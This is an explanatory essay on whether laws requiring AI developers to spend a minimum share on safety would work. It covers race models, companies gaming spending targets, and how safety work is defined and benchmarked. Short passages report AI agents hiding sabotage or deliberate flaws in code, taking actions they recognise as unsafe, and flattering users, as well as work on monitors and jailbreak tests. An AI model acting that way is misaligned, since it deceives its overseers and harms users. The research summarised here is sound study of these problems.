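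*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. A simple contest in which a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total performance shows one reason. A monopolist gains nothing by improving, because it is already certain to win. If one of two equal companies improves by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent, compared with about 0.8 percent if there are five.

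Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which all of them race, even though each expects to lose from reaching the goal. More resources per company always bring advanced AI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below that number. This supports a minimum safety-spending requirement in a crowded industry, where companies would otherwise choose maximum speed. The result comes from a theoretical model in which each company chooses only once.

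Jensen's model shows how the price of compute changes that choice. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each developer buy compute and split it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The important number, *θ*, measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it gets stronger.

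If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, doubling both amounts of compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.84. If *θ* is 0.5, it multiplies them by 1.19. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes AI safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Otherwise, a tax on chips would make AI more dangerous unless the government spent the revenue well. They checked this result for many combinations of values but did not prove it.

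Their equations also show a weakness of any fixed percentage. If *θ* is 1.5 and compute grows 3.8 times in a year, as Anthropic's compute bill did, keeping the same safety share would cut the odds of avoiding disaster by 28 percent. Safety compute would have to grow 7.4 times to keep the odds the same, so a 5 percent share would have to rise to more than 9 percent. But nobody knows *θ* for the models that worry people most.

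### When faster development cancels the gain

Safer methods can also encourage developers to go faster. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver speeds up because the car has seat belts.

A minimum safety-spending requirement can speed up AI development without lowering risk. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $20 billion, its chance of causing one is proportional to its speed, and going 1 percent faster is always worth another $10 million. The developer will accelerate until the risk reaches 5 percent, where going another 1 percent faster adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, or $10 million in expected losses. If the required spending then funds research that halves the risk at any given speed, the risk falls to 2.5 percent, and going 1 percent faster adds only $5 million in expected losses. The developer will accelerate again until it is moving twice as fast and the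 risk is back at 5 percent.

The safety gain cancels out exactly only because each 1 percent of speed is always worth the same. If extra speed becomes less valuable as a developer goes faster, some of the gain remains. If it becomes more valuable, perhaps because a clear lead would win almost the whole market, the developer could end up with a higher risk than it had before the spending floor.

Limited compute makes this harder. In Gan's equations, doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, which is impossible for a developer that already uses half of its chips for capability research. The most extreme response to a 14.8 percent safety share would be to stop serving customers and use the other 85.2 percent for capability research. By his equations, the chance of catastrophe would then be about 66 percent, undoing roughly half of the reduction from 75 to 58 percent. A developer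 could still buy more chips, or drop precautions that use no compute, such as testing a model for longer before release.

There is little direct evidence on how developers would respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race and found that players who fell behind took more risks. This suggests that the danger is greatest when a developer's rivals have already used safer methods to speed up, although a laboratory game is a weak guide to how a company with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

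In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two companies keep racing when the risk of disaster is low but cannot keep racing when it is high. Safety research that lowered the risk might therefore restart a race that fear of disaster had stopped.

Believing that safety has improved can change a developer's behavior in the same way as a real improvement. Jensen and colleagues treat a developer that thinks safety is cheap as seeing less need to invest in it. If executives took a high safety share as proof that their models were safe, they could speed up development even if the safety research had achieved little.

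Risk compensation also limits how much a floor can add to a risk ceiling, because a developer at the ceiling could use every safety improvement to move faster. A regulator who wanted risk to fall would have to lower the ceiling as safety methods improved. A customer minimum is a more direct defence, because a developer that may use only 5 percent of its compute for capability research has few chips left to speed up with.

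## How a spending target comes apart from its purpose

A developer that must spend a quarter of its research budget on safety can meet the requirement by doing more safety research or by changing what it counts as safety and as research in its accounts. Changing the accounts is usually cheaper. Economists and social scientists have studied this kind of problem for about 50 years, often in central banks, schools and government offices.

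### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply because it had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark that appears in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In a first-person account reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line, but also recalls that these relationships seemed to break down most severely for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

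The American social scientist Donald Campbell was more concerned than Goodhart with how people behave. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) warned that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. Campbell seems to have had the idea first, according to Manheim (2020) in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. In Goodhart's version, a statistical relationship can break down simply because people adapt to a new policy, even if nobody cheats.

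The best-known wording of the problem comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She observed that the auditors looked less at students' education than at what the institution provided for it. A safety-spending floor would have the same limitation because it would measure an input to safety rather than safety itself.

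### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which often occur together. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from ordinary error. A coach who chooses basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but probably not the best ones. Similarly, a reported safety share equals the real share plus some error, because accountants classify borderline projects differently. Suppose real shares average 5 percent, the errors average zero, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A developer that reports 11 percent then has an expected real share of only 8 percent, because half of its lead over the average is expected to be error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form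 to beat. A regulator who knows the size of the errors can discount high reports.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure to meet a target pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has studied it. A wind gauge that works well in a breeze may read too low in a hurricane. Anthropic spends an estimated 6 percent of its research compute on safety. Even if developers at that level were reliably safer than developers at 2 percent, nobody could infer much about developers at 25 percent.

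The regulator's intervention can also break the link between spending and safety, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Today, a high safety share may be a sign that executives worry about their models, and the same worry may lead them to delay risky releases. A law can raise the share without making executives more worried, so the delays would not follow. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores, which does not improve their learning.

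Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people exploit a target because their goals differ from those of whoever set it. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Developers that care mainly about profit would have a similar reason to produce whatever the law counts as safety spending. Well-meaning managers can also lose sight of a target's purpose through "strategy surrogation", which Manheim describes as forgetting that a measure is imperfect and treating it as the goal itself.

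### The measured task and the unmeasured one

Even a developer that reports its spending honestly could respond to a spending floor by neglecting safety work that the floor doesn't measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why, using a dispute about paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. For an AI developer, the measured task would be spending on safety research, and the unmeasured task would be taking care, for example by delaying a release after a warning sign or studying a question whose answer might be unwelcome.

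In the two-task version of their model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus *α* for each unit of the measured result. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best rate is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*² × [*C*₁₁ − (*C*₁₂)²/*C*₂₂])

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and is positive when the two compete for time. *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error, and *r* is the worker's dislike of risk.

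The worker gets no bonus for the unmeasured task, and does it only until more would be unpleasant. Each extra unit of measured work brings that point closer, so the worker does *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ fewer units of unmeasured work. The formula's numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

The table gives the best rate when the measure contains no error and *B*₁, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1.

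| How the tasks interact | *C*₁₂ | *B*₂ | Best rate, *α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| They compete, and unmeasured work is worth twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| They compete, and unmeasured work is worth three times as much | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the fourth row, the employer would do better to discourage the measured task, even though the task is useful and perfectly measured. Measurement error moves the best rate closer to zero. If *rσ*² is 1, the best rate in the second row falls from 0.5 to about 0.29.

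Holmstrom and Milgrom get a stronger result for a builder who divides attention between finishing on time and working carefully, when the homeowner can measure only punctuality. If a job done without any care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed fee, because even a small bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their attention into finishing on time. This assumes the builder is willing to do some careful work without a bonus, as some developers would presumably take some care without a law.

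A spending floor does not fit the model exactly. It penalises a company for spending too little instead of paying it for every extra dollar, so once the company complies, it has no further incentive from the floor to shift effort to safety research. A company can also hire more people, whereas a teacher's time is limited. But chips and experienced researchers are scarce, and a developer rushing to reach 25 percent might take its best safety staff away from checking the next release.

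To limit the damage, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. A developer could similarly keep release decisions away from managers who have to meet the spending target. They also show that an employer can encourage unmeasured work by making competing activities less rewarding. A cap on capability research might do this for AI, because a developer has less to gain from rushing when it cannot use the time saved to train a stronger model.

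### A 25 percent floor met on paper

Another hypothetical developer has a research budget of $10 billion, including $0.5 billion of real safety work. Under a 25 percent floor, it must report at least $2.5 billion of safety spending. It already spends $1.9 billion on monitoring its models, protecting them from theft, and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves). The company relabels all of this as safety work and moves $0.1 billion from other research to new safety projects. Its reported safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, although its spending on real safety work has grown by only a fifth, to $0.6 billion. Some of the relabelled work may well make models safer, but the company was already doing it.

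Next, the developer moves $2 billion of capability work to a joint venture that the law does not cover. Its official research budget falls to $8 billion and its reported safety share rises to 31 percent. The floor now requires only $2 billion, so the developer could switch its original $0.5 billion of safety work to capability research and still comply.

| Stage | Official research budget | Reported safety work | Reported share | Real safety work | Real share of all research |
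|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| After relabelling | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | 25% | $0.6 billion | 6% |
| After moving capability work | $8 billion | $2.5 billion | 31% | $0.6 billion | 6% |
| After cutting the original safety work | $8 billion | $2 billion | 25% | $0.1 billion | 1% |

In the last row, the developer obeys the letter of the law while doing a fifth of the safety work it did before.

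### Closing the accounting routes

A regulator can expose relabelling by recalculating earlier years under the new labels. By its own broad definition, this developer was already spending $2.4 billion, or 24 percent, on safety before the law, so the law has raised its share by one percentage point. The regulator could then require an increase over that baseline. But this would disadvantage companies that had already raised their spending, and a developer that saw the law coming could postpone safety work to keep its baseline low. The regulator would also need detailed old records, which developers may not have.

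Auditors could also check projects at random. Relabelled work makes up 76 percent of what the company reports, so if projects are equal in size and auditors choose five at random, the chance that none of the five is relabelled is less than one in a thousand. But auditors also have to recognise relabelled work, which requires judgement about what counts as safety. Manheim adds that people may see random checks as unfair.

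Shrinking the base is less efficient than relabelling. Each relabelled dollar brings this developer a dollar closer to compliance, while each dollar it moves off its books lowers the requirement by only 25 cents, or by five cents under a 5 percent floor. The usual defence is to calculate the base for the whole corporate group, including joint ventures. But a company that also makes phones or runs a search engine might then have to spend more on safety because of unrelated research, and a regulator may have no power over a foreign subsidiary's accounts.

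A developer can also inflate its reported safety spending by overpaying an affiliate. If it pays a sister company $300 million for safety tests that cost $100 million to run, it reports $300 million of safety spending, but the corporate group that owns both companies keeps $200 million as profit. Similarly, most of a donation can return to the developer if the nonprofit that receives it spends the money on access to the developer's models.

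To prevent this, a regulator could count only what the recipient spends on research and subtract any money that returns to the developer. Auditors would then need the recipient's accounts as well, and small nonprofits might turn down useful donations to avoid the paperwork.

### The cheapest work that qualifies

A company that really spends the money can still choose the safety work that takes the least away from its products and research. For example, it could repeatedly run standard tests on old chips. If it counts 50 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, it can report $100 million in spending. But if nobody else would pay more than 50 cents an hour for those chips, it has given up only $25 million. The tests also need few of the skilled researchers its capability teams want.

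Regulators can respond by adding measures, such as a minimum share of the newest chips or of senior researchers' time. Manheim sees some value in this, because people neglect what isn't measured. A school scored only on reading and arithmetic, for example, has no incentive to teach science. But each new measure gives companies something else to game. He also warns against dictating methods too closely, because counting teachers' classroom hours could discourage them from planning lessons.

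Outside experts could grade the quality of the research instead. They might notice that the hundredth run of a test produced no new information, but their time is expensive, and a company could learn to please them rather than do better research.

### When the floor becomes a ceiling

Companies that already spend more than the minimum may decide that the legal minimum is enough. Manheim gives an example from aviation. Regulators limited how long airline crews could work, and airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may have ended up working more than before.

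Suppose three developers with equal budgets spend 3, 5 and 10 percent on safety, an average of 6 percent. If a 5 percent floor leads all of them to spend exactly 5 percent, the lowest spender spends more, but the industry as a whole spends less. Researchers can check whether companies bunch at the minimum under existing rules, such as China's research-spending thresholds for tax relief and India's requirement for corporate social spending.

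One countermeasure is to forbid a company from cutting the share it spends on safety below the previous year's. But executives would then hesitate to fund a large temporary project, because they would have to keep the share at that level afterwards. A public ranking would give companies a reason to exceed the minimum without locking them in, but also a reason to keep inflating their figures. Manheim sees thresholds as better in this respect, since a company that only has to meet a threshold is under less pressure to distort the measure.

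### Spending in a hurry

An annual deadline also encourages hasty spending. US federal agencies can lose money they have not spent by the end of the financial year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies' spending on purchases in the last week was 4.9 times higher than the weekly average for the rest of the year. At that rate, the last week accounts for almost 9 percent of the year's purchasing.

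In a 2013 working paper, Liebman and Mahoney compared quality ratings for information technology projects and found that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value. One agency could carry unused technology money into the following year, and it had neither a year-end spending spike nor a drop in quality. This supports the idea that the spending deadline causes both, although a single agency may differ from the others in other ways.

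A developer that has spent $2.2 billion of its required $2.5 billion by the start of December has a month to spend another $300 million. Building a good research team takes longer than that, so the company would probably buy chip time or sign contracts with whoever was available. Its purchases might be worse than a government agency's, because officials usually want what they buy, while the developer may only want to avoid a fine.

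The usual remedy for a December spending rush is to let unspent money carry over. Liebman and Mahoney estimated in 2013 that letting agencies do this could raise welfare by up to 13 percent, and that intermediate policies could achieve much of that gain. For AI, the drawback is delay, because early safety research does the most good in Gan's equations. A regulator could let companies carry over at most a tenth of the requirement, which would avoid the worst of the rush without permitting long delays.

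### Obeying the rule without achieving its aim

Better audits would catch many of these tricks, but a company can follow a rule faithfully and still not achieve the rule's purpose. Organisational researchers call this means-ends decoupling, as distinct from policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that growing demands for accountability and transparency press organisations to match their practices to their policies. This pressure can lead organisations to carry out more of what they promise without making the promised activity effective.

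Suppose a developer spends an extra $2 billion on safety research, with no relabelling or hidden subsidiaries. Most of the money could go to methods that stop working on the next model, or the research could find a serious danger and executives could release the model anyway. The company would pass an audit of its spending in both cases.

Drift from a spending target's purpose is hardest to prevent where nobody can see clearly which practices produce which results, as in much of AI safety. Stricter rules can make the problem worse. A precise list of qualifying projects would make it harder to relabel other work as safety, but it would also keep money in those projects after researchers had found better ones. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) responds to Frank Wijen's article on a similar trade-off between compliance and achievement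 in sustainability standards.

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers to study the effects of companies' social programmes as well as whether companies carry them out. A regulator could do the same for AI by having outsiders test whether safety methods funded under a spending minimum still work on newer models two years later. This would be slow and require access to those models. Outcomes are easier to measure in health care, where American insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums mainly on care, so their record can be used to test whether meeting a spending ratio improves results.

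### When an imperfect measure beats none

Supporters of a floor can reply that the developer that relabelled $1.9 billion still added $0.1 billion of new safety work, which is better than nothing. This holds if the new work is worth more than the costs of the rule plus the care it displaces. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the marginal benefit of the new work, *B*₁, must be greater than the value of the care each unit of it displaces, *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, before counting the cost of audits.

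Suppose a spending floor leads to new research that costs $100 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm. After another $50 million for audits and paperwork, the net benefit is $250 million. But if executives feel reassured by the 25 percent share they spend on safety and release a model a month early, adding $300 million of expected harm, the floor causes a net loss of $50 million. The case for the floor is much stronger if safety research and careful release decisions support each other, for example because newly hired safety researchers notice problems that delay a bad release.

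The harm from a spending target also depends on how far a company can inflate its figure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, relying on the measure does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. For example, suppose four developers' real shares of spending on safety are 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. The last three overstate their shares by one percentage point, while the first relabels a whole data centre as safety spending and reports 30 percent. Only the first developer, which has the lowest real share, would pass a 25 percent floor.

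The floor could then weaken the more honest companies. An honest rival with the same $10 billion budget and $0.5 billion of safety work would have to move $2 billion out of other research, more than a fifth of what it spends there, while the company that relabels its work moves $0.1 billion. The honest company would fall behind unless it relabeled its work too. A badly designed floor could therefore leave the least careful developer in the lead, which may be the best argument that such a floor is worse than none.

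A limit on relabelling would make the reply more convincing. If the law let the developer count at most $0.5 billion of its spending on monitoring, security and post-training, the developer would need $1.5 billion of new safety work instead of $0.1 billion. The limit might discourage spending on security, which also matters, but it would stop one broad category from filling most of the quota.

A low floor is also safer than a high one. With a 5 percent floor, this developer would already comply and have little reason to disguise anything, but it still couldn't cut its safety work to 2 percent. Regulators could also collect data on safety shares under one fixed definition for a year or two before penalising anyone. They would then know that this developer's share was 24 percent under a broad definition and 5 percent under a narrow one before it had much reason to hide the difference.

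## What counts as safety work

The developer in the previous section's example spent either 5 or 24 percent of its research budget on safety before the law, depending on whether monitoring, security and post-training count. To get a single figure, a regulator has to decide which harms the law addresses, whether it covers daily operations as well as research, and how to treat work that also improves the product.

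### Seven kinds of work

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, counts this as technical safety research. Some of the index's expert graders doubt how much such research helps, because "detection is not prevention". Engineers who understand a model better may also find ways to make it faster or more accurate.

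The institute also counts research on tests for dangerous capabilities. To learn how much harm a model could do, testers have to get the best performance they can from it, and they sometimes train it for the task. OpenAI told the institute that it had trained gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, on biological and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous it could become in the hands of malicious users. An auditor who saw only the training run might conclude that OpenAI was trying to make the model better at hacking.

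Oversight research looks for ways to supervise a model whose work people cannot fully check, for example by having a second model point out its mistakes. The institute also counts this as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues against counting it, because developers will need better-than-human feedback to keep improving models once they outperform people, and oversight research therefore removes an obstacle to stronger AI. Supporters reply that without it, nobody could tell whether such a model had hidden deliberate flaws in code it wrote. Both descriptions are accurate, so oversight research is the hardest of the seven to classify.

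Training models to follow instructions prevents some accidents and also makes the models easier to sell. In its survey of companies, the institute puts this training under "immediate product safety", separately from long-term research.

Monitoring is closer to an operating cost. OpenAI uses a powerful reasoning model, set to its highest effort, to review what its internal coding agents do. The AI Futures Project counts better monitoring as a use of safety compute, while the Future of Life Institute grades it separately from research. Whether monitoring counts toward a spending minimum matters because it can use a lot of compute. If a monitor used one hour of chip time for every 19 hours the agents used, it would take 5 percent of the total. A developer could then meet a 5 percent floor on that compute without doing any safety research.

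Cybersecurity protects a model's weights from theft, but a company would guard such a valuable secret even if its models were harmless. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a count of safety papers by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, defines safety very broadly and includes security. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on protecting weights out of its grades because companies rarely disclose it. Research on finding software flaws is harder to classify because it can help both defenders and attackers. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws, which could be repaired or exploited.

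Whether content moderation counts as safety work depends on the harm it prevents. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that more than ten technical staff at its Safety Center work on product safety, including classifiers, which screen what users ask and what models answer. Yet the institute credits Z.ai with no published technical safety research. The institute also lists classifiers under product safety in its survey, but names Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" among constructive attempts to deal with existential risk. Almost identical software could block insults, which mostly protects a company's reputation, or instructions for making a virus, which might prevent a catastrophe.

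### Training from human feedback

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop training from human feedback in 2017 as a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. People choose the better of two answers from a model. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to give answers the second scores highly. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

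The safety argument for training a model on people's choices is that it should make a powerful model less likely to follow an instruction literally and do something its user never wanted. People can also reject harmful answers. But they also prefer correct code and clear summaries, so the same training produces a better product. Ren and colleagues describe critics who call this "business alignment".

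Results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions with scoring meant to reflect human preferences, suggest that general ability can make up for a lack of chat training. Some of the best models without chat training scored higher than many with it. Chat models were also worse at judging their own accuracy, with calibration errors 11.5 percent higher on average. Rewarding answers that people like can also encourage flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable.

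Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model on people's comparisons of its answers, and a tenth of those answers concern dangerous requests. A regulator could count the full $100 million because the training aims to align the model with what people want, or $10 million because only a tenth of the work concerns danger. If the law counts only spending that the developer would not have made for commercial reasons, the amount that qualifies may be close to zero.

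In 2017, it would have been reasonable to count all research on training models with human feedback as safety work, since nobody knew whether customers would pay for the result. Today, a company could hardly sell a chatbot without some training of this kind. Safety research can become ordinary product development within a few years, so any legal definition of safety work would need regular revision.

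### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. To find out which safety tests made this easy, they combined scores on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score is the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the models, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in their scores.

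They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The value of *ρ* ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings. If four models rank in the same order on both tests except that the top two swap places, *ρ* is 0.8. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

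| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally | 0.33 |
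| Calibration error | Knows how likely it is to be right | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A company could raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model. Scores on tests of moral knowledge correlated with capability, but scores on tests of moral behavior did not.

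The paper gives BBQ, a test of social bias, as an example of misuse. One version asks questions with no clear answer to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and scores on it have a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The other version supplies the answer and serves only as a comparison. Its scores have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

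The study is about tests, so it can't show whether a particular project should count as safety work. For example, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, but a researcher could still use it to compare two ways of improving the same model's estimates. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is any good. The study left out interpretability and other areas that had no established tests.

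### Later tests gave less stable answers

The 2024 figures come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which newer models have since overtaken. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety tests for AI agents. They found that the link between safety scores and capability could depend on how researchers calculated the scores.

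In the R-Judge test, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The usual score correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues counted only how often models recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16. The usual score is also easy to game. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527), higher than five of the 21 models tested.

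The choice of models mattered just as much. For recognising safe records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20. A regulator would have classified this as a capability test after testing the first nine models, but not after testing 20.

The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability also differed. Ren and colleagues found correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 on three jailbreak tests, while Wang and colleagues found 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. The tests were different, so this does not prove that newer models had changed, but it is still a good reason not to write the 2024 results into law.

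Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one company to another. This supports one idea behind the earlier study, that developers can influence safety separately from capability. The evidence is limited because they ran each model only once per test and cannot say what caused the differences.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests, describes early evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe but take it anyway, a gap similar to the one between moral knowledge and behaviour in the 2024 results.

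*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) casts doubt on separating safety from capability. GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 simply because it could help design a weapon, and safety also depends on who uses a model and where. On that view, a regulator who removes capability from a safety score also leaves out part of the danger.

Some safety work makes models less capable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes research in which making models safer reduced their accuracy. A company has little commercial reason to pay for such work, so a spending floor should prioritize it.

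### How surveys draw the line

People who count safety research have also had to decide what qualifies, and their answers vary. *How we define AI safety*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, explains that the staff found no authoritative definition, so they wrote one, labelled papers by hand and trained a classifier on their labels. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that they chose to look beyond existential risk. Some people in the field had criticised this wider use of "safety", while others had welcomed it.

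Even on a broad definition, less than 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a language model to classify papers at three leading conferences and puts the share at 0.3 percent in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The two surveys cover different years and kinds of publication, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

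The totals differ far more. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024. The Future of Life Institute credits its nine companies with 127 publications from 2023 to May 2026: 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, nine for Meta and four for Alibaba. The gap is largely because universities publish far more than nine companies do, but the institute also defines safety work much more narrowly. It counts only work that might plausibly help avert large-scale risks, and excludes papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

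Narrow counts of the same companies agree more closely. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the 31 months to July 2024, or about 2.6 a month. The institute's figures for those companies in 2023 and 2024 total 56, or about 2.3 a month. The periods only partly overlap, and the two counts could include different papers despite their similar totals.

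Whether safety work includes ethics makes a large difference to the total. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by keywords and found 2,874 purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. Counting all of them gives 2.2 times as many papers as counting only those purely about safety. This matters for Bengio and Hinton's one-third proposal, which covers both safety and "ethical use".

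Whether a paper is classed as safety or ethics can depend on its vocabulary. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines whether researchers describe harm to people in terms of safety or ethics, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) takes a broader view of the field and finds many papers on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without causing damage in the process. A legal definition that broad could let a company count research on steadier robots toward its required safety spending.

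### Five ways to settle it

Suppose a law aims to prevent catastrophes, and a developer claims two $100 million projects as safety spending. The first trains a model to find mistakes and hidden sabotage in code written by AI agents. The model helps people supervise the agents, but the company also uses it to improve its coding product. Assume half the cost serves safety. The second project is a filter that stops a children's chatbot from swearing, which is useful but does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A perfect rule would count $50 million for the code checker and nothing for the filter.

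| Method | Code checker | Filter | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list that includes oversight and content filters | $100 million | $100 million | $150 million too much |
| Test of purpose | $100 million | $0 | $50 million too much |
| Test of effect on capability | $0 | $100 million | $50 million too little for the checker, $100 million too much for the filter |
| Peer review | $100 million | $0 | $50 million too much |
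| Outside auditor | $30 million to $70 million | $0 | Up to $20 million either way |

A closed list of qualifying work is easy to administer and predictable, but it goes out of date. Removing content filters from the list would correct the larger error but also exclude filters that block instructions for making weapons.

A test of purpose works better only if the company is candid. Its managers could describe the swearing filter as a trial run for blocking dangerous instructions, which would raise the error to $150 million. Ren and colleagues point out that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is often called safety work by default. A company can also change its definition of safety after promising to devote a share of its resources to it, as OpenAI did. Documents written before a project began would be better evidence of its purpose than a description written for the regulator.

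A developer could test a new method's effect on capability by training the same model with and without it. Suppose the code checker cuts the share of sabotage that gets through from 30 to 12 percent, while the model's coding score rises from 60 to 63. A rule against any capability gain would exclude the project despite its large safety benefit. A gentler rule would have to set how large a coding gain to allow for a given reduction in sabotage. Excluding every project with spillover would also discourage the safety methods that companies are most willing to adopt. In Gan's model, spillover itself adds little to the risk.

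Peer reviewers can recognise that the filter contains no new science. But they judge whether a paper is original and sound, not how much of its budget served safety, and their reviews may take months. They might also reject the repeated tests developers need before each release. They can review only what a company shows them, although the AI Futures Project's publication rule would give them more to read.

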